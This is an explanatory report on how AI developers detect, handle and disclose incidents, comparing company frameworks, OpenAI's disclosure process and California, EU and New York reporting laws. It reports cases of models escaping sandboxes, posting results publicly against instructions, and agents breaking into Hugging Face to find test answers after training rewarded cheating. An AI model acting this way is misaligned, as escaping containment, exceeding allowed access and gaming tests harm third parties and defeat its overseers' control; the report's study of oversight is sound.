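# Incident response and disclosure at AI developers: plans, internal culture and incentives

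## What incident response and disclosure mean for an AI developer

An unreleased OpenAI model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models, with instructions to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to isolate it from the outside world, and posted the results on the public site GitHub. After this and similar episodes, OpenAI paused staff access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that could halt a session, and then restored limited access. OpenAI disclosed these events on July 20, 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

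An AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way a company builds or tests it, causes harm, unauthorised access or a serious near miss. An incident-response plan is a developer's written procedure, with named roles, for detecting, assessing, containing and recovering from incidents. Disclosure means telling people outside the company about an incident, and a disclosure commitment is a developer's stated promise to do so. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of "incident" in use and finds that some cover only harm that has already happened, while others include near misses. Legal categories tend to be narrower. The GitHub posting injured nobody, so it probably counts as an incident only under the broader definitions.

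### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use three terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them most clearly. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief in May.

Developers, researchers and governments continually share information with one another about weaknesses and threats, mostly before anything has gone wrong. They keep doing so only as long as they trust the others not to use the information against them. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

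Incident reporting means that a developer notifies a designated authority, within a fixed period, of any event that meets a set definition. A law or an agreement usually requires this, though a company can also report voluntarily. Information flows mostly from the developer to the authority.

Incident response means stopping and repairing the damage from an incident as it unfolds, while the facts are still unclear. The developer's technical, security and legal staff lead the response and may bring in outside lawyers, forensic specialists or, in serious cases, a government agency.

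Confusing the three causes practical problems. Companies will say less in a sharing forum if speaking there triggers a duty to report. An authority that wants the root cause in a report due within days will get a guess, because the responders will still be investigating. A law that requires reporting does not by itself provide the staff to act on the reports. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a broad definition of a reportable event makes serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and that a vague definition leads each company to report different things.

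These points are sensible, but the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to do the reporting, and its preference for narrow duties and generous deadlines suits its members. The main disagreement is over near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, whereas some researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues want developers to report every incident and near miss to an authority, because harms that look small individually can add up. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses like those in other high-risk industries. Under the Forum's design, other companies would learn of an event like the GitHub posting only if the company involved chose to tell them.

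### The stages of a response plan

AI developers inherited the incident response plan from computer security, where the usual American reference comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, adapts the NIST scheme to AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Manuals use different labels, but the work falls into eight stages, and at six points a person has to decide: whether this is an incident, how bad it is, who else inside must know, whether to stop the activity, whom to tell outside, and when to start again.

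Incident response begins with detection, when an automated monitor raises an alert, an employee notices something odd, or an outsider calls. Nelson and colleagues recommend a channel for reports from outsiders, such as a caller's claim that one of the organisation's systems is attacking theirs.

In triage, somebody checks whether the alert is real and, if it is, declares an incident. The rest of the plan starts only after that declaration, so it never starts if the responder explains the alert away. In its technical report on the July 2026 breach of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI described a rule for the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour. These alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and if the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

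The severity rating determines how quickly people respond to an incident and how many are involved. Nelson and colleagues call rating incidents, and ranking them accordingly, perhaps the most critical decision in the process. They suggest considering how important the affected system is, how the incident affects data and operations, how far the activity has progressed and how easily the organisation can recover. CoSAI adds regulatory exposure and the number of systems or people the damage could reach.

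Escalation passes the warning up to people with more authority or wider responsibility. Nelson and colleagues call this "elevation" and use "escalation" to mean adding staff or time, which can confuse people who move between security manuals and AI companies' documents. Whoever holds the warning, often someone quite junior, has to judge whether it is serious enough to disturb a senior colleague after hours.

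Containment means cutting a network connection, revoking passwords, ending a training run or replacing a model with an earlier version. It takes time and money and may prevent responders from seeing what an intruder does next, so the plan should specify who can order it. In ordinary companies, the leadership may keep the power to shut down critical services. CoSAI's sample division of roles makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, while engineers do the work and lawyers advise. Containment needs to be fast because some effects can't be reversed. OpenAI quickly closed its model's GitHub posting, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and several later record entries cited it.

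The CoSAI scheme puts lawyers in charge of notification. Communications staff write the statement and the incident commander is only consulted, so the person who knows most about the event does not decide what the company tells outsiders. This protects the company from careless admissions, but it also leaves the decision to disclose to people whose job is to limit the company's liability.

CoSAI recommends that engineers validate a model's performance and safety before returning it to use after an incident. OpenAI ran a similar check on its long-running model. Staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on, and judged that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. The test was reasonable but small, and OpenAI assessed the results itself while wanting to bring the model back.

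After an incident, CoSAI recommends a "blameless post-mortem", a review that looks for causes without punishing the people involved and gives each repair an owner and a deadline. Nelson and colleagues want responders to pass on lessons as soon as they find them, rather than wait for a final review, because serious incidents now often take weeks or months to resolve.

Decision rights are an organisation's rules on who may stop a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or allow a restart. CoSAI's sample table assigns five activities, but allowing a restart is not among them. OpenAI listed "approving restoration" among the decision rights it still had to clarify for incidents caused by a misbehaving model.

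### Who needs to hear, and what

Five groups may need to hear about an incident, and no single statement serves them all.

The affected party needs facts it can act on immediately, such as which of its passwords have leaked, which systems to check, and whom to call. It does not need to know the cause, and a developer that waits to find the cause before calling leaves that party exposed.

A regulator needs enough information to judge how serious the event is and whether it could happen elsewhere. The report templates that Sidhu and colleagues compared all cover the timeline, the system involved, the cause and the harm. They differ on how much a company must know when it first reports. The European Commission accepts a likely cause at first and expects a definite one in the final report, while the OECD would have whoever files the report work through detailed categories of cause from the outset.

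Other developers need to learn the attack technique and the countermeasure soon enough to check their own systems for the same vulnerability, but they don't need the victim's name. The same description also helps attackers while any developer remains vulnerable, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum uses closed channels.

Developers can easily forget to keep their own staff informed during an incident. Responders need to know what has been done and what comes next, while other staff need to know whether the model is safe to use and what warning signs to watch for. The employee who first reported the problem also needs to hear what happened as a result, or they may not report the next one.

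The public needs to know whether it is at risk, what happened and what the company has changed. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to prepare for the press in advance, because journalists sometimes hear of an incident before the organisation tells them.

### Why AI incidents fit ordinary security plans badly

Nelson and colleagues give seven examples of a security incident, and all of them involve an attacker doing something like flooding a website, stealing credentials or planting ransomware. In the Hugging Face breach, the intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was running on a test it had set. NIST's formal definition of an incident covers this case because it includes violations of an organisation's own security policies. But responders learn to ask who is attacking and how to keep them out, and neither question helps much when the attack comes from an experiment their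 own colleagues are running.

CoSAI wrote its framework for AI, but no entry in the framework's summary list of incidents fits well when a model breaks into another company while trying to finish its task. The list includes poisoned training data, stolen models, biased decisions and criminals using AI for fraud. The nearest entry is "unexpected/harmful outputs", which is meant for bad text.

AI incidents also have different warning signs. Security software watches network traffic, logins and files, whereas Microsoft's security blog lists strange patterns in a model's output, a jump in user complaints and changed behaviour after an update as signs of an AI incident. Many organisations do not yet collect these signals. People fill part of this gap by reporting problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people, not automated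 monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers all sorts of service failures, so it is weak evidence of how often monitors miss a misbehaving model, but it does suggest that a company could miss many problems if nobody spoke up. A model that the developer uses only internally has no customers to complain about it, so only employees and any victims can notice a problem.

After an ordinary break-in, responders close the hole, remove the intruder's software and restore a clean backup. When the cause is a model's own behavior, restoring a backup of the model doesn't help, because the backup behaves the same way. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced part of the trouble to a training run that contributed to the model, during which elaborate cheating was rewarded and became more frequent. Fixing that is a job for the researchers who train models, and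 few security plans include their contact details.

So no single team is clearly responsible for the event. The security team may see odd network traffic, researchers may see a model cheating on a test, and specialists in alignment (the work of making models pursue the goals their makers intend) may see the beginning of something worse. Each team can classify the event in its own terms and carry on. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories and can need several specialist teams at once. It also acknowledged that the leaders who handled the early response had not been aware of what another team had already seen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current response practice more broadly as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

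### What decides whether a plan works

A plan can fail because it promises too little, because nobody inside uses it, or because the company gains by keeping quiet.

Developers' promises are the easiest part to establish. Their policies are published, statutes add duties that no company can waive, and outside assessors score the policies' wording. These scores measure commitments on paper. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for its escalation procedures, in part because the policy it examined said the company "will develop" them.

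It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company's internal culture lets the plan work. Incident reports show where a warning stopped, but the company involved often writes them and chooses what to include. Employees can describe what happens to people who raise concerns, although those who talk are not a random sample, and some have signed agreements that limit what they may say. Research on hospitals, airlines and space agencies has a longer record to draw on, but its findings may not apply to AI developers.

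Economists have theories about when firms reveal bad news, and they can test them against data on breaches and share prices. Public agencies answer to ministers, auditors and voters instead of shareholders, so an agency can have an incentive to withhold bad news to protect a minister. The evidence on agencies comes more from single cases than from large samples.

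## What the companies' own documents promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published a framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. METR, the non-profit that published the comparison, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It found nine recurring elements, such as capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards) and protection against theft of the model. Incident response is not one of the nine, though some of the policies may still mention it. The companies evidently wrote the policies to decide whether to build or release a model, and gave less thought to what happens after something goes wrong.

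The table covers eight of the main developers, including the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42. The middle columns give METR's reading of whether each policy sets conditions for halting. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's findings from late 2025 on whether companies promise to notify a government about dangerous capabilities. The institute is a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

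| Developer | Framework, December 2025 | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Promise to notify a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Yes | Yes | "Will notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | "Aim to share" |
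| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Not surveyed |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | No | None found |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No | Not surveyed |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Not surveyed |

### Who may stop a model

The conditions for halting depend on what a model can do and whether the developer has adequate safeguards for it. Meta, whose wording is among the firmest, says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the release of a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches its Critical threshold. xAI commits to less. It outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may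 utilize", and METR found no conditions under which it would halt development. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and sets no threshold of dangerous capability at which the company would have to stop.

Defining when to halt doesn't establish who can make that decision. If an engineer on night duty sees a training run behaving oddly, critical thresholds are little help to her, because the model may be below all of them. She needs to know whether she can stop the run herself or has to wake somebody up.

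OpenAI has since answered part of that question. Its 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, set out in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), makes pausing the default. This improves on a capability threshold, although the rule assigns the job to teams rather than to a single named person. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a further control, under which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI "may" take these decisions to its internal Safety Advisory Group, but doesn't commit to doing so. Reviews of this kind control the move from one stage to the next, so they don't help when a model misbehaves partway through a stage.

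### OpenAI's response plan in outline

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the company's compliance document under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two pages of the public document describe an AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

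Under OpenAI's plan, a report can come from an automated monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident "if necessary". OpenAI then works on longer-term repairs while checking whether any law requires it to report the event.

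These are the stages of an ordinary security plan, and the outline is sensible, but it gives little detail about the decisions people would have to make. OpenAI mentions a procedure for determining severity but does not give the levels, and it mentions response teams but does not say who leads them or who can order a shutdown. The review afterwards is optional. OpenAI says it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", while CoSAI's framework recommends one as a matter of course.

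OpenAI promises to notify outsiders only when the law requires it. If it determines that an incident is reportable, it "will gather relevant information" and report it to the authorities within the required deadlines. This promise adds little, because a company has to obey reporting laws anyway. For all other incidents, OpenAI commits only to considering whether outreach is "advisable".

The scope is uncertain too. The framework's risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Its examples of severe harm are a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths from one incident. OpenAI says the response plan is broader and covers incidents that no law requires it to report. But an outsider can't tell from the outline how the company would classify a break-in at another firm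 by a model still in testing.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The institute surveyed developers for its late 2025 index and asked about incident response. OpenAI replied that it had "formal incident response plans for key areas of operations", with protocols specific to AI safety. It listed escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas across several functions, and described close coordination between research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy staff. It also claimed that it could quickly roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide, or restrict what a model could do, for example by cutting off its use of tools.

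OpenAI supported one of these claims with an example. Within the previous year, it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after finding that it made the model too flattering. This is decent evidence that the company could reverse a change to a product, but much weaker evidence about a training run or an experiment, where the model has no earlier release to return to and the people in charge are researchers who want the run to finish.

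The institute nonetheless entered "No information found" for OpenAI under frameworks for reporting serious incidents, as it did for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This entry is compatible with OpenAI's reply, because a company can have a good plan for handling an emergency and no published procedure for telling an authority about it. The entry also describes only the public record. Google DeepMind had promised to share some information about dangerous capabilities, and Google had published a report in January 2025 on attackers' attempts to misuse its Gemini models, but the institute found nothing from the company on how it would report an incident of its own.

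Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered the same question more specifically. It reported that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this within the past year, including on internal deployments. It also reported a live emergency drill, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and government contacts it could reach within 24 hours. The institute relied on the company's word, as it did with OpenAI, but an inspector could check whether a drill took place or a rollback was completed within 12 hours much more easily than OpenAI's stated aim of responding "in a rapid, coordinated way".

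### "Will notify" and "aim to share"

Only two of the five Western companies in the survey had made a promise to a government about dangerous capabilities. In the policy the institute examined, Anthropic wrote, "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity". Google DeepMind wrote, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". Anthropic would break its promise if it failed to send the notice, whereas Google DeepMind could share nothing and still say that it had aimed to.

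The companies' conditions widen the difference. Anthropic's notice is due when a model needs stronger protection than the ASL-2 Standard, the lower set of safeguards it applied to its models in 2025. Google DeepMind's aim applies when a model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and when sharing would help make frontier AI safer. Google DeepMind itself judges whether these conditions are met.

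A case from 2025 shows how the two promises differ. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think both decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Both then added safeguards. Anthropic's policy required it to notify the US government as soon as its model needed the stronger protections. Google DeepMind could reasonably conclude that its safeguards had mitigated the risk, in which case even its aim to share no longer applied. So Google DeepMind might never tell the government about a model as capable as the one Anthropic had to report.

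Neither sentence sets a deadline or names an agency, and both apply when a developer finds that a model has a dangerous capability. If a developer had already told the government that a model was dangerous, these promises would not require it to report that the same model later broke into someone's server. An incident can also happen without such a finding, as the model that posted its results on GitHub did not have to cross a new threshold to cause one. Google DeepMind's wording might cover an incident that revealed a serious risk to the public, but it states only an aim.

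In October 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, responded to Singapore's request for immediate notice of incidents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, he said that once OpenAI was confident it had identified an incident, it would "immediately reach out" to the affected organisation. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

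OpenAI decides when it is confident, so it also decides when the "immediately" in Lehane's promise takes effect. The company had already accepted a stricter rule elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, whose deadlines start when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident. A company that notices such an incident in the first week and investigates until the sixth could keep Lehane's promise and still miss a European deadline.

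Lehane's defence was that some governments would like a deep analysis before anyone contacts them, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". That is probably true, but it is a reason to send a short warning at once and an analysis later, and it doesn't justify leaving the date of the warning open.

### Promises that move between versions

Companies revise these documents often, and a revision can change a promise without changing its main verb. The Future of Life Institute found the same Google DeepMind commitment in versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework, so the company kept "aim to" when it could have changed it to "will".

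Anthropic's promise to notify the US government is harder to follow because the policy around it has changed so much. The promise predates version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, later listed version 3.1. By August, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also updated its thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that help develop novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as its rules for redacting and reviewing risk reports. Because the notice depends on a model's capability, a developer that raises a threshold has to notify the government later or about fewer models, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

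Anthropic's commitment to stop has changed more openly. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin. Calvin says version 3 abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about a model's risks. He also says a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is weaker than the main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Calvin is an opponent of the company and chose these descriptions to sting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and supporting SB 53. Anthropic deserves some credit for making them voluntarily. But a past delay doesn't oblige the company to delay the next model, which was the purpose of the older commitment.

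Calvin's point about internal deployments matters most for incidents, because an internal-only model can cause harm before any customer has used it. Anthropic's August report includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and describes how the company reviews a model before internal use. But this is a periodic risk report, so a reader who wants to know about a particular incident may have to wait for the next edition.

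OpenAI has mostly added new documents without replacing the old ones. Its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company said it would revise it. By then OpenAI had also published the governance framework, and in September it added two more documents, one on disclosure and one on training. The training document, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, offers early guidelines for structured arguments that a training run is safe, including a part on investigating incidents. OpenAI calls such arguments an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. An employee or regulator who wants to know what OpenAI has promised about a particular event has to work out which document applies.

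### Publication afterwards

Several developers were already publishing reports about misuse before 2026. The Future of Life Institute lists eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, and two from Anthropic in 2025. The reports describe how fraudsters, hackers and propagandists tried to exploit the companies' models, and how staff caught them. They are useful to other defenders and comfortable for a company to write, because it stopped someone else's wrongdoing. A report that a company's own model broke into a server is far less flattering. Meta publishes quarterly reports about abuse of its social platforms, but the institute found none about its frontier models. xAI says it aims for "public transparency" about its risk policies, but has not said whether it will report on misuse or misbehaving models.

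On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases in which a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Six reports on such cases accompanied it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had included them in the documents that accompany a new model.

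Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a case and ask the company to make it public. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and technical staff decide whether to publish. This leaves the decision to people who understand the event, whereas CoSAI's scheme puts lawyers in charge of notification. But they all work for OpenAI, and the company has not yet developed the "more objective" disclosure criteria it says it wants. It was also still working on how to report such incidents to the US government.

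OpenAI puts each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. It has set no timetable for complex cases, which need a deeper inquiry and include those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company.

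The deadlines therefore cover the cases that matter least to outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone onto the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). If the framework had existed in July, it would have set no deadline for telling the public about the breach, the best-known incident of the year.

A break-in involving another company takes longer to understand than a model that hides a mistake in a summary, and a hasty account could be wrong or expose the victim to further attacks. OpenAI could still publish a short notice about a complex case within a fixed number of days and explain the cause later, since it accepts in the same framework that it can publish before it has fully solved a problem. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, raised a more basic objection shortly before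 the framework appeared, telling Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He wanted the law to cover such events.

Fixed deadlines are possible, since Anthropic sets them for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* describes rules that take effect in January 2027. The firm or volunteer who maintains the software gets 30 days to fix a serious flaw before Anthropic makes it public, and 45 days for a lesser one. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the limit is seven days. The comparison isn't perfect, because security researchers have used deadlines like these for years and a software flaw is easier to define than an incident. Still, Anthropic keeps its general rule while allowing exceptions for software that is hard to repair, and a developer could do the same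 for its own complex incidents.

### What a fuller text contains

METR's example framework, which it released for any developer to copy, shows what these documents could include. METR wrote it from the standpoint of an imaginary company, drawing mainly on the EU's code, and revised it in November 2025 to incorporate SB 53. METR does not recommend the framework as ideal, and says in the later version that it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels. Even so, the framework fills several of the gaps described above.

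The chapter on who is responsible for risk includes a section on readiness for serious incidents, next to sections on resources and on a healthy risk culture. This placement makes sense, since a response plan is of little use without staff or candour. The imaginary company commits to reporting serious incidents "with defined timelines based on incident severity", so a worse event brings a shorter deadline. It also uses what it learns from incidents when it next looks for risks in its models, whereas in most company frameworks risk assessment runs only from test results to safeguards.

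METR is also much clearer about unreleased models. One threshold in the August version covers a model that can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. The developer would tell government bodies, safety organisations and the public about such a model's abilities, even if it was used only internally. Another threshold covers a model that could sabotage critical work inside the company, for instance by undermining safety research or taking computing power without permission. The developer would publicly disclose that a model had reached this level, whether or not it had released the model. Neither promise includes Google DeepMind's condition that the risk be "unmitigated". The November version adds a separate kind of report on the risks of internal use.

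These disclosures still depend on a model's capabilities, so they would warn the public that a model is dangerous but not necessarily report something it had recently done. The section on serious incidents has to cover that.

METR's notes also suggest why real frameworks include so little about incidents. METR interprets the EU's code as requiring a framework to describe how the developer meets commitments 2 to 6, which deal with assessing and reducing risk. The duty to report serious incidents is commitment 9, so on that reading a developer could meet the code's requirements for a framework and leave incidents out. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote partly to comply with California's law, does include them, under a heading that uses California's term, "critical safety incident".

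### Plans that outsiders cannot read

Most of the documents that staff would use in an emergency are private. OpenAI mentions an AI safety response plan and a separate cybersecurity response plan, but has published neither. It has some good reasons not to publish them in full, since a complete plan would show an attacker which signals the company watches and how to reach its engineers at night. But a list of severity levels, or the job title of the person who can stop a training run, would help a regulator considerably without helping an attacker much.

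Publishing the whole plan still wouldn't show that anyone follows it. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI described formal plans, escalation thresholds and on-call rotas, but gave no sign that it hadn't settled who makes decisions. Less than a year later, after the Hugging Face breach, the company still had to clarify who had that authority in incidents caused by a misbehaving model. The 2025 plans may never have assigned it, or may have assigned it only for more familiar emergencies, such as a bad product update. OpenAI's survey answer would have been accurate in either case.

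## What the law requires developers to report

California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to an authority, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. Developers can't change these requirements the way they can change their own promises. Under all three laws, the developer first decides whether an event counts as a reportable incident, so the definitions of an incident matter at least as much as the reporting deadlines.

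### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its incident rules apply to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

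- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside any evaluation meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

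A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault.

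Every category except deception requires actual harm, so if a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections define the same term more broadly and also count a theft of weights that damages property, but the legislature did not use that definition for reports.

Most cyberattacks and most unsafe behaviour by AI systems fall below the law's threshold for reporting. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) suggested a broader duty when it gave "cyberattacks or unsafe behavior by autonomous AI systems" as examples of what companies would have to report.

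### What the state receives, and who sees it

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

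The SB 53 reporting form needs to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions an official would want answered after an event like the Hugging Face breach, and a developer could comply with the law without answering any of them. The questions include how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it alerted the victim.

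Developers file these reports confidentially through a channel described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request. The legislature exempted them because releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. After weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

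From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will probably be vague, because so few companies train models of this size that almost any detail would identify the developer.

The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the act.

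The same penalty applies to a large developer that breaks its own published framework, in which it must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to the company's promises, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken them, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

### Europe's deadlines by type of harm

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". They must also describe possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

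- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Under its Measure 9.3, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for the remaining kinds of serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

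Developers must report a hacked server sooner than a death. This makes sense if the deadlines are meant to stop damage from spreading, because an attack on one network can reach others within days.

But the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A company that has not signed the code could argue that a break-in is not a serious incident unless it also causes one of the harms in the Act. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* makes the related point that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

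The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned the safety and security of models. A company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers. California's reporting law gives Cal OES no comparable power to demand answers.

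### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. The main difference in reporting is that New York gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, while California normally gives 15 days. A company that sells the same model in both states will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

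| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and code of practice | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California |
| First report due | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 72 hours |
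| Recipient | Cal OES | AI Office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Unreleased models | Included | Doubtful | Included, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. SB 53's duty to report covers any frontier model, including one still in training, so the breach is not excluded just because one model was unreleased. The reporting form also has a place for incidents involving internal use.

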